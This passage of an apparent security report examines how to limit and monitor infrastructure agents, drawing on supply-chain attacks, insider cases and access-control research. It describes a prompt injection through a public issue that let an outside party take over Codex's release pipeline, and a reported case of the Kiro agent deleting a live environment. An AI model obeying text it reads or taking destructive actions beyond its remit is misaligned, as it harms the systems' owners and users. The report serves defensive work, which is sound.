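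This works because the author's name on a commit is only text that the sender supplies. GitHub separately records which account pushed the commit, but a developer who skims a project's history sees the name first. Unit 42 says the technique had been public for more than ten years when the tj-actions attackers used it.

The fake commits added a workflow that sent the repository's secrets to the attackers every time anyone pushed code. They also altered the project's JavaScript files to capture passwords that visitors typed into web forms. The attack began on 8 July, and Checkmarx noticed it on 24 July. Checkmarx learned of the stolen tokens by inspecting account activity with some of the victims. GitHub showed the log of token use only to enterprise customers, so other owners could not be sure whether anyone had used their tokens.

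Checkmarx and GitHub both say the attackers used the false name to lower suspicion. GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* describes it as "an attempt to trick users into trusting the commit". Checkmarx adds that the attackers knew many developers do not check Dependabot's changes.

That makes the fake Dependabot commits the best candidate so far for the third failure, too little suspicion, but both sources only infer what the attackers hoped for, and neither measured what developers did. Some owners may have seen Dependabot's name and moved on, while others may not have looked at the repository that month, in which case a commit under a stranger's name would have survived just as long. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to compare how often developers opened the fake commits with how often they opened similar ones under an unknown name.

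Removing all of Dependabot's access would not have stopped any of these commits, because they were pushed with the developers' own tokens. A monitor should therefore check which account pushed a change before trusting it as a bot's work.

Attackers evidently still think posing as automation accounts is worthwhile. GitGuardian's *Four credential harvesting campaigns hit open source ecosystems in two weeks* describes an automated campaign on 18 May 2026 that pushed malicious commits to 5,561 repositories within six hours. It used four invented bot identities and messages that imitated CI maintenance, such as one about adding a "build optimization step". Because the disguise takes almost no effort at that speed, attackers' use of it is only weak evidence that it works.

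### An agent misled by what it read

The attackers in the thefts and forgeries above needed somebody's secret, but an outsider may not need one to influence the actions of an AI agent that reads text from the public.

OpenAI uses its AI coding agent, Codex, to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post in Codex's public repository on GitHub. When a new issue arrives, a workflow has the agent read it and suggest labels. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, found that they could write an issue that the agent treated as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. By combining this attack with several other weaknesses, they gained control over the process that publishes Codex's official package on npm, a registry for JavaScript software. Developers download that package millions of times a month.

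Worty and Madder work for Depi, a company that sells software for finding such weaknesses, and published their account on 11 November 2026 with OpenAI's permission. They describe what a real attacker could have done and do not report that anyone did it.

Labelling issues is about as harmless a job as an agent can have. Judging by the role alone, the worst result to expect is a mislabelled bug report. A script that chose labels by keyword would have had the same role, but unless it had a bug, the wording of an issue could have changed only which label it picked.

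The main failure was again one of access, though of an unusual kind. Worty and Madder needed a chain of flaws to get from the labeller to the release process, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI deliberately gave the labeller permission to publish software. An auditor who read only its listed permissions could easily have missed the connection. An auditor would learn more by asking what else runs on the same systems and whether one job can leave behind anything that another job will later use.

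Depi's platform had flagged the possible weakness automatically, and Worty and Madder say that customers contacted the company convinced it was a false alarm, because they could not believe that Codex, of all tools, was vulnerable. This is one of the few places in these cases where somebody gives a reason for dismissing a warning, but the evidence is limited. It is a vendor's anecdote about its own product, and the customers seem to have trusted Codex's reputation more than its role as a labeller. They were also judging a report about a possible weakness, and had not seen the agent do anything.

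### Damage without an attacker

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to a live system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the system's environment.

Amazon publicly disputed this account, saying the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It described the outage as small, affecting one service that customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one geographic region. Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

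Both accounts have weaknesses, since the newspaper relied on anonymous sources and Amazon sells Kiro, but they conflict less than the dispute suggests. Access controls determine whether an agent can delete an environment, but the agent decides whether to try. Amazon addressed the access controls in its reply and said little about the agent's decision. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but might have hesitated to delete a live system in order to change it. Nobody has published enough about the task to say which was more likely.

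The evidence is strongest for excess permission, which is Amazon's own explanation. The change also seems not to have been reviewed. The Financial Times reported that it went ahead without the second person's approval Amazon normally required, and Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Since no one reviewed the change beforehand, the case can't show how suspicious a reviewer would have been.

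Kiro also differed from the bots in that it was working with an engineer's permissions, so a control written for automation accounts might not have applied to it. An organisation that looks for its infrastructure agents by listing its service accounts will miss any agent that uses a person's login.

### Listing the threats to one agent

The same three threats apply very unevenly to the invented agents in the audit table.

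The main risk with the backup agent is theft, because its key gives access to every file on 40 servers. If the agent is an ordinary script, the text in those files is very unlikely to mislead it, since it copies the files without interpreting them. Even without an attack, a faulty run could replace good copies with bad ones if the agent can overwrite files in the vault as well as add them.

The log collector runs scripts on 300 machines, so whoever steals its account may be able to run commands on all of them. Its logs also contain text written by strangers. A web server records the addresses that visitors request, and a login page may record the usernames they type, including made-up ones. A script stores this text without acting on it. If the owner replaces the script with an AI agent that reads the logs and repairs what it finds, anyone who can reach the login page can write text that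 the agent will read and may act on. The owner would need to add this threat to the list even if the account, its role and its permissions stayed the same.

The release builder is in much the same position as HashiCorp's bots. It holds a signing key, and its owner should find out which workflows on which branches can read it, including branches created later. The audit also let a bot merge version-number changes without review, provided it could alter only one file. According to Unit 42, the malicious commit at tj-actions changed a program file, so a rule like that would have blocked the automatic merge. It would not have stopped the attackers from moving the version labels, because the stolen token let them do that directly.

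## What insider cases teach about support staff with wide access

System administrators install updates, restore lost files and set up other people's accounts. The work requires access to almost everything, and few colleagues can tell what a particular command is for. This makes them the closest human parallel to infrastructure agents. Courts and official inquiries have closely examined several administrators, often including their motives, which published cases of stolen bot accounts rarely reveal.

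Dawn Cappelli led the technical research on insiders at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. She told eWeek that technology alone can't detect insider crimes, because a malicious administrator uses authorised access to do what he does every day. She said monitoring can't distinguish malicious activity from routine work "unless you know when to look".

### Edward Snowden at the NSA

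In 2012 Edward Snowden was a contractor working in Hawaii as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents he had given to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee investigated for two years and concluded that he had removed more than 1.5 million classified documents from the agency's networks.

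emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016), a critic's page-by-page notes, says the committee dated the first downloads to July 2012, almost a year before the first news story. Snowden used wget, a common program that can fetch large numbers of files automatically. He has said that he was moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. The committee's shorter summary, from September 2016, also says he abused his administrator access to search his co-workers' personal drives. Snowden and other critics vehemently deny the committee's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

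The disagreement about July 2012 illustrates Cappelli's point. Moving files between sites is ordinary work for an administrator, so a log of the downloads would look much the same whichever account is true. A monitor would have needed to compare the log with something else, such as a work order listing the files and their destination.

Excess permission is easier to establish. According to Internet Law Commentary's *Edward Snowden*, the committee found that the NSA let people use removable media, such as USB drives, that their work didn't require. None of these accounts describes a colleague who saw the copying and ignored it because Snowden was an administrator.

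### The deleted government databases

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Court papers call the contractor Company-1, and Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identifies it as Opexus. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*.

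According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection at about 4:50 p.m., and he tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb's access still worked. At 4:56 he opened an agency's database, blocked other users from connecting or making changes, and deleted it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds.

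According to the department's announcement of the verdict, the deletions took several hours, so a monitor who reads the logs the next morning would still be too late to stop them. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all the public-records requests they had received between 14 and 18 February. The short period suggests that backups preserved most of the older data.

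Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026 and is due to be sentenced on 16 December, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

The password charge concerns a request made 17 days before the firing, when Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database, where he could get it in readable form. Closing both accounts on time would have protected the databases, but it would not have prevented the password lookup, because Sohaib was still an employee with working access when he ran the query.

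### What CERT found about saboteurs

The most detailed figures on such people come from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint study by CERT and the US Secret Service. It covers 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which a current or former employee or contractor set out mainly to sabotage an organisation or harm a particular person. All took place in the United States, in sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government. The researchers found the cases in news and court databases and in Secret Service investigations, then read the case records and interviewed investigators, company representatives and one of the insiders.

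Of the insiders, 86 percent held technical jobs, and 38 percent were system administrators. When hired, 57 percent received administrator access and another 33 percent received other privileged access. Only 43 percent still had authorised access at the time of the attack, and 59 percent had left the organisation.

CERT's later *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of civil liability. Losing a job was the most common source of stress, recorded in 375 incidents, followed by resignation in 245. Saboteurs most often changed or deleted critical data. The guide's summary of the data doesn't break offenders down by job or level of access, so the 2005 percentages remain the most useful on that question, although the cases behind them are more than twenty years old.

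### Why these figures do not measure risk

The 86 percent is the share of known saboteurs who held technical jobs. It doesn't show how dangerous technical staff are, because that depends on what share of them become saboteurs. To calculate that share, a researcher also needs to know how many people held such jobs and never sabotaged anything.

Administrators' relative risk depends on their share of the workforce in the organisations where such sabotage could occur, and that number is missing. If they made up 2 percent, then committing 38 percent of the known sabotage would put their rate per person at about 30 times everyone else's. If they made up 38 percent, their rate would be the same as everyone else's. A 38 percent share is too high for most organisations, but 63 percent of the victims were in information and telecommunications, where technical staff are common. Even a rate 30 times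 higher could be very low in absolute terms.

The mix of jobs also depends on which crime the researchers choose. Sabotage often requires privileged access, so a sample of saboteurs will include many people who had it. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006) describe the typical insider who committed fraud as a current employee in a non-technical, non-managerial job. The 2005 study left out cases mainly aimed at stealing information, so it would have excluded someone like Snowden.

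Keeney and colleagues say that their cases "may or may not be representative", partly because organisations are reluctant to report insiders. Offenders also appear in court records only if someone catches them. If monitors watch one role closely and neglect another, they may catch more offenders in the first role even when people in both roles misbehave equally often.

The study's figures don't show how closely organisations monitored their administrators. People outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71 percent of the incidents, often because a system had stopped working. That suggests that monitoring was poor, but the study doesn't compare it with how the same organisations monitored other employees. It therefore can't show whether the organisations monitored administrators less because they trusted the role, or monitored everyone poorly.

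### Controls on administrators

The cases are more useful for judging controls, because an investigator can ask whether a particular measure would have interrupted a particular attack.

Under two-person approval, a system carries out a dangerous command only after a second authorised person confirms it. Keeney and colleagues recommend this for system administration and for changes to critical data, since a malicious insider would then need an accomplice. The company had left Muneeb Akhter's access open, but requiring approval to delete live databases would still have stopped him at 4:56, provided that he couldn't switch the requirement off and that the second person wasn't his brother.

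After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA adopted 41 technical measures, including two-person control of every place where someone could access data, according to a report carried by VOA. In August 2016, more than three years after they began, four of the agency's planned security improvements were still unfinished, according to the House Intelligence Committee. Two-person approval doubles the staff needed for each action and delays urgent repairs, so most organisations can use it only for a few actions that would be hard to undo. The approver must also understand the command, and might still approve it too readily because a trusted colleague asked.

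Separation of duties gives different parts of a job to different people, such as having one person write a change and another release it. Keeney and colleagues describe an administrator at a defence manufacturer who moved the company's critical software onto a single server and intimidated a co-worker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a program he had planted earlier deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. If someone he couldn't pressure had kept a second set of tapes, the deletion would have caused a much shorter interruption. An infrastructure agent that can delete both files and their backups creates the same danger.

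Logs can identify an attacker only if they survive the attack. In the 2005 study, system logs helped to identify 70 percent of the insiders, but 76 percent had tried to hide their identity, their actions or both. Muneeb Akhter twice asked an AI tool about clearing logs within an hour. The usual protection is to copy each entry immediately to a separate server that the administrator can't log in to. This preserves the evidence, though it doesn't prevent a deletion. An alert on the copied log could also have warned the company after the first few databases were deleted.

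Employers can fail to remove all access when staff leave, as the contractor did when it cut off one twin but missed the other. In the 2005 study, 26 percent of the insiders attacked after leaving because their employer had not disabled their access. Another 31 percent attacked even though it had been disabled. Cappelli said in PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) that some employers take the right steps but the insider finds the "one access control gap that was overlooked".

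In 65 percent of the 26 cases with information on the point, the organisation had not changed its shared passwords when the employee left. The key to an automation account is a shared password if several administrators can read it. When one of them leaves, the organisation should close that person's own login and replace every such key. It should also check the scheduled jobs that person wrote, because a planted program can run long after its author has gone.

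### Replacing administrators with software

In August 2013 Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told a conference in New York that the agency was also cutting its number of administrators by about 90 percent and automating much of their work, Reuters reported.

Automation removes some opportunities for theft. If a program moves files from Maryland to Hawaii, no administrator needs to handle them, and nobody can use the move as an excuse to copy something else. But the program needs much of the access that the administrators had. Anyone who can change its code or steal its key gets that access too, so the agency would have shifted its trust to the software and the smaller group of people who maintained it.

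The NSA kept more privileged users than it had planned, so its experience can't show whether replacing them would have made it safer. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed software to monitor what they did. Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the conclusion that the reforms "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the insider threat.

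### Limits of the comparison

Much of the advice about insiders depends on noticing an unhappy person. In the 2005 study, 84 percent of the incidents were at least partly acts of revenge, and 80 percent of the insiders had already drawn attention through behaviour such as arguments, lateness or poor work. A manager who notices this can talk to the employee or temporarily watch the account more closely. A backup script has no such behaviour to notice. An AI agent may produce text that sounds resentful, but nobody has shown that such text predicts sabotage as a dispute with an employer might. A change to the agent's code, model or instructions is probably a better reason to watch it more closely.

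Fear of punishment also doesn't apply to infrastructure agents in the same way as to people. Of the insiders, 85 percent had not considered how severe the consequences might be. This is weak evidence about deterrence in general, because the sample excludes anyone whom the prospect of prison deterred, and that prospect may well restrain many administrators. A script can't respond to a threat of prison, and an organisation has no good reason to assume that an AI agent will. Controls that block an action therefore matter more for infrastructure agents than controls that rely on someone facing consequences later.

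Twenty human administrators differ in training, habits and loyalties, but an organisation may use a single AI model for backups, log collection and release building, with only the instructions changed. If a kind of misleading text fools the model in one job, it may fool it in all of them, and the same failure could then occur on hundreds of machines at once.

Two-person approval is weaker when both reviewers are copies of one model, because they are more likely to miss the same harmful changes. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of harmful changes, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same changes. The share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). If each misses 10 percent, two independent reviewers together miss 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5 percent, and with a correlation of 1 they miss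 10 percent, so the second review adds nothing.

Mehta found that agents often took different routes when given identical inputs, so a second copy of the same agent may catch an occasional slip. It is much less likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training or from a misleading document that both copies read. A better second check would be a person, a different model that doesn't see the same document, or a fixed rule such as "never delete a database that has no recent backup". Different models may still share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar data, and two human colleagues can share blind spots too.

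Investigators can rerun software, which is a large advantage over investigating a person. Nobody can find out what Snowden would have done in July 2012 without the job of moving files, but an investigator can rerun a backup script on a test machine, with the same files and settings, and watch every step. With an AI agent, the investigator can repeat the task many times with and without one suspicious document, and see whether removing it makes the harmful action less frequent.

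To repeat an agent's run after something goes wrong, the organisation must already have recorded the exact version of the model, its instructions, everything it read, and each command it issued along with the system's reply. If an outside company runs the model, the organisation should also find out how long that version will remain available. One repeat that goes well proves little, because the agent may choose different steps on the next run. The agent's own explanation of its actions may be wrong, so the log of commands is better evidence.

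## Limiting what an infrastructure agent may do

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone receives a record of the action, recognises the danger and responds in time. Limits on permissions don't need a reviewer, because they stop the account from carrying out the action. They also work when the reviewer would have trusted the account's name, as when HashiCorp's secrets server refused the attackers' connections.

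Limiting an agent's permissions also makes it easier to monitor. If a backup agent has no permission to change files, any attempt to change one should trigger an alert, since no normal run should produce it. An administrator should settle permissions first and then decide how to monitor what the agent can still do.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005). The main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule also helps investigators, because if few programs hold a privilege, there are few to examine when someone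 misuses it.

A program can hold only the permissions it needs and still do harm with them on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had to record usage statistics in a file in a company directory, so the staff let it write to any file there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

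Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. It could write wherever either allowed. The obvious repairs don't work well, because banning debugging output to the directory would block some legitimate requests, and a rule protecting the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed.

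Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describe an invented case much like Hardy's in their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives an AI agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

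Removing the agent's access to the logs would prevent that deletion, but the same insider could still have the agent patch and restart every server at the busiest hour of the day. To prevent this, the system must also check whether the requester has the right to order the work.

An AI agent is especially easy to misuse in this way because it receives both instructions and data as text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, says operators must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, the agent's permissions determine how much an attacker can do through it.

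### Separating reading from writing

An agent that diagnoses faults needs to read configuration files and logs, but it doesn't have to make the repairs itself. It can send a proposed change to a second program that has permission to carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest defining separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" for this purpose.

The program that makes changes should accept only requests in a fixed form, such as "restart this service on this machine", and check the values in them. If it carries out whatever text it receives, a misleading log entry can still cause a harmful change by influencing what the log-reading program sends it.

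Read access also needs limits, because an agent that can read a secret and connect to the internet can leak it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. The split requires maintaining a second program and slows repairs.

### Granting permission for a task

An account may exist for years even if each of its tasks may last only minutes. The agencies advise limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times that a task requires. A backup job that runs for an hour each night would then have access to the files only during that hour. Someone who stole its key at noon could not use it to read the files until the next run.

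The system should also check permission at each request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts and then relies on that stored decision, which is a form of role-based trust. Because nothing checks the later requests, an attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can use the agent to reach sensitive account functions.

The agent must not be able to define its own task, or it could grant itself any permission. A scheduler or an approved work order can define the task instead. This is inconvenient when an unusual overnight repair fits none of the defined tasks, so administrators will need an emergency procedure that leaves a record.

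### Short-lived secrets

In an August 2026 post on agent identity, NIST notes that giving an agent long-lived keys is often the fastest way to set up a trial. The keys can easily stay in place when the trial becomes a permanent service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing them with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The agent requests a new credential from an issuing service at the start of each job, and the machine or CI service it runs on can confirm its identity.

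Expiry protects an organisation that misses some stolen secrets when replacing them, as Aqua did after the first theft from Trivy. If the stolen credentials had lasted only a day, the attackers would have needed a way to obtain new ones when they returned weeks later.

Short lifetimes for secrets give much less protection against malicious code inside a running job, which can steal a valid secret and use it within seconds. They also make the issuing service a valuable target. Dehghantanha lists it among the parts that undermine the security of the whole system if compromised. If the service fails, every agent stops when its current secret expires, so an administrator may reasonably choose a lifetime of a day over one of ten minutes.

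### Release keys and unreviewed code

A CI system runs new code before anyone has reviewed it, because reviewers want to see the test results. The jobs that run those tests should therefore hold nothing worth stealing. Release and signing keys belong in a separate job that runs only on reviewed code and uses its own machines and storage, so that nothing passes to it from a test job. Tests that need a real login, for example to create a cloud server, can use a throwaway account with a spending limit and no access to anything else.

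*Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026), a guide from the security company Socket, covers trusted publishing and release approvals. With trusted publishing, a software registry accepts releases from one named workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived token. The project then has no stored publishing key to steal. An attacker who can change or start that workflow may still be able to publish, so a person should approve each release. Urgent fixes must then wait until an approver is available.

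### Delaying routine updates

Agents that install updates can bring in malicious code within hours of its publication. A waiting period gives researchers and scanning tools time to find it first. The update bot Renovate introduced such a delay in 2019, because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours and a withdrawn package could break a build. GitHub added a delay to Dependabot in July 2025 as a defence against attacks.

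*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them, about 9 percent, had adopted a cooldown delay. Projects that kept the delay could configure it separately for each kind of package. Of those 251 configurations, 97.2 percent set a general delay, and 64.3 percent of these set it to seven days. The study did not measure how well the delay protected projects, so seven days is a common choice without much evidence behind it.

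A project that waited a week before installing new releases would have avoided the first malicious Trivy version, which Aqua contained within hours. No practical delay would have stopped the SolarWinds tampering, which went undetected for months. In the tj-actions attack, the attackers moved existing version labels to malicious code, so a delay counted from a version's original release date would have let it through. Specifying the exact commit instead of the label prevents this.

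A delay also holds back security fixes, and Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research that associates outdated components with security risk. Fixes for known flaws should skip the delay, but only if a public advisory confirms the flaw. An attacker can write "urgent security fix" in an update's description. The delay also needs testing. One project in the study had written `default` where Dependabot expected `default-days`, so it had no delay.

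### Suspending an agent

An administrator may have to stop an agent before knowing whether anything is wrong. If stopping the agent also stops the service, staff will hesitate, which will give an attacker more time.

Suspending an agent means blocking new logins, revoking credentials already in use, ending current jobs and preventing the scheduler from starting more. Disabling the account may not be enough, because existing sessions sometimes continue. The agent must not have permission to reverse any of these steps.

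Each service also needs a way to manage without its agent. If a log collector stops, machines can store their logs until it returns. A machine that writes 2 GB of logs a day and has 20 GB free can do this for ten days. Someone must know how to make backups by hand. Most organisations can go without new releases for a few days, but they need a way to publish an emergency fix.

Staff need to rehearse the procedure during working hours. They suspend the agent, measure the time until its last action, check that the service still works, and then restore the agent. The May guidance recommends testing such procedures, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) separately advised organisations to have a way to interrupt or halt agents.

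Restarting an agent too early can undo the work of containing it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, recommends verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The Trivy case supports this advice, because the attackers got back in after containment.

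### Official advice on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this literally could hardly use AI for backups, patching or releases. But the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages, so an organisation could begin with an agent that only reads and recommends, then let it make a few changes that are easy to undo.

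The agencies' recommendation to give agents trust scores, and to lower the scores after unusual behaviour, could bring role-based trust back. Restricting an agent that behaves strangely makes sense, but giving an agent more access after a quiet year would be risky, because an account can have a clean record until the day someone steals it.

The agencies support their advice with invented scenarios and don't measure how well it works. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations in August 2026 to use sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls. NIST is still working towards standards for agent identity. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

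### Microsoft's system for network agents

Microsoft has combined several of these limits in a system for managing the network in hundreds of data centres. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe eight months of its use with more than 20 AI agents and more than 60 playbooks. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. Every request must pass five layers, and any of them can refuse it:

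1. **Platform:** the account must belong to an approved security group.
2. **Tool:** an agent may have access to the service that maps the network but not to the one that connects to devices.
3. **Function:** within a tool, it may look up a device but not change the device's settings.
4. **Parameter:** it may not enter certain values, such as an environment name that begins with "prod", for production.
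5. **Context:** it may act only under certain conditions, such as during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

In Microsoft's system, each request carries the identities of both the agent and the person it is acting for, and the system allows only what both may do. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, could do anything that either it or its user was allowed to do. Microsoft's rule would have protected the billing file, but it would also have prevented the compiler from recording its statistics, because users had no right to write to the statistics file. Microsoft's system has a comparable drawback because it requires the person to have an active session, which can make agents unavailable for incidents outside working hours.

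The AI agents can't change network devices or the core platform. They recommend a change and pass it to a playbook with limited write permission. The riskiest changes require approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

Malik and colleagues call the agents read-only by default, but their access table lets agents write to some other services, including telemetry, subject to each tool's rules. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that shows operators the state of the network, so an agent that altered it might mislead them. The separate audit trail, which Malik and colleagues describe as immutable, would help investigators afterwards.

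Malik and colleagues report that there were no unauthorised writes over the eight months, and that the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at the reported rate of 450 agent operations a day.

These results show that a large service can operate under strict limits, but not how much harm the limits prevented, because there was no comparison group of similar agents under the old rules. The 47 attempts may not have been attacks, since Malik and colleagues say that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they imagined abilities they did not have. The count also leaves out any attempts the system failed to detect, and a harmful change that the rules allowed would not count as an unauthorised write.

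A record with no failures may also be partly due to chance. If something has never gone wrong in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Malik and colleagues count 1,474 playbook runs, so if each was an independent opportunity for an unauthorised write, the true rate could be as high as about one in 500. This calculation is little help in estimating the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the case that the rules don't cover.

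Microsoft could learn more by running recorded requests through both the old and new rules and having people judge each request where the two disagree. It could also pay outside testers to try to get past the limits.

### How much trust a playbook deserves

Microsoft gives playbooks more access than AI agents because a playbook's code is fixed and people have reviewed it. This is a good reason to trust what a playbook will do, since reviewers can read 60 playbooks but not every plan an AI agent might make. An agent misled by text in an incident report can request the wrong playbook, but it can't invent a new command for a router.

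Running only fixed code doesn't ensure that the caller is legitimate. Attackers started Trivy's existing release automation, and it published a malicious version. Hardy's compiler also ran fixed code, which Hardy says was correct when it was written. The code became dangerous later, when staff gave the compiler more permission. A playbook review should therefore cover the playbook's permissions and who can start it, and the owner should repeat the review when either changes.

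A legitimate caller can also run a playbook at the wrong moment. Suppose a playbook restarts a router after checking that a second one can carry the traffic. Two agents start it at the same time, one for each router. Both checks pass, both routers restart, and the site goes offline, even though each agent followed the playbook.

The playbook could prevent this by reserving both routers before it checks them, so that a second run has to wait. Microsoft's context layer gives some protection by limiting time and the number of devices. But requiring an active incident adds little security if anyone who sends in a fault report can open one.

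Playbooks may also have more access than they need. In Microsoft's system, the engines that run fixed workflows have all the permissions of the service identities they use. If many playbooks share one identity, a flaw in any of them could expose permissions meant for the others. Separate identities would limit the damage but give administrators more accounts to maintain.

### Cutting a log collector's permissions

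The hypothetical log collector from the audit reads logs and runs scripts on 300 machines. Suppose its owner lists everything it may do and reduces each permission in turn.

| Present permission | After the cut | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Runs any script | Runs three reviewed scripts | Collecting a new type of log waits for a review |
| Runs as an administrator | Runs as an ordinary account that may read logs | Staff must change the settings of programs whose logs only administrators can read |
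| Reads all logs | Reads all except payroll logs | Someone must log in to the payroll server to investigate its faults |
| Deletes local logs after sending them | Cannot delete; each machine removes logs after ten days | Machines need more disk space |
| Changes and deletes records in the central store | Only adds records | Duplicates stay until a storage administrator removes them |
| Uses one permanent key everywhere | Uses a different key on each machine, renewed daily | Collection stops if the issuing service fails for more than a day |
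| Connects to any address | Connects only to the store, the issuing service and an internal update server | The vendor no longer receives automatic fault reports |
| Installs updates immediately | Waits seven days, except for confirmed security fixes | Other bug fixes arrive a week later |

The owner should first remove the agent's permission to run any script, because it is the most useful to an attacker. Before making any cuts, the owner can spend at least a month recording which permissions the agent uses, so that the record includes month-end jobs. Some unused permissions may still be necessary for rare events, such as restoring a failed disk. Some permissions used every day may be unnecessary, because a program that runs as an administrator uses those rights whether it needs them or not. The owner should therefore try each cut on about ten machines before applying it to the rest.

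After the cuts, the agent can still read most of the company's logs, and someone who steals a machine's key can send false records from that machine for up to a day. Monitoring has to cover both risks. If an AI agent later takes over diagnosing faults, it should have its own account with read access to the central store. It can request the three scripts by name, but it doesn't need the collector's key.

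## Deciding how many routine actions to review, and which

An agent with tight permissions can still do harm, so someone must choose which of its permitted actions to inspect. The review budget, the number of actions that reviewers can examine in a given time, limits how many can be inspected. Even a very suspicious reviewer cannot flag a harmful action that was not chosen for review.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

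Suppose a company's infrastructure agents perform 1,000,000 actions in a day, and 10 of those actions are harmful. A monitor catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the agents perform only 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful, the same monitor raises about 100 false alarms, and about one alarm in 11 is real.

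The share of alarms that are real is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. People who judge an alarm by *d* and *f* alone commit the base-rate fallacy.

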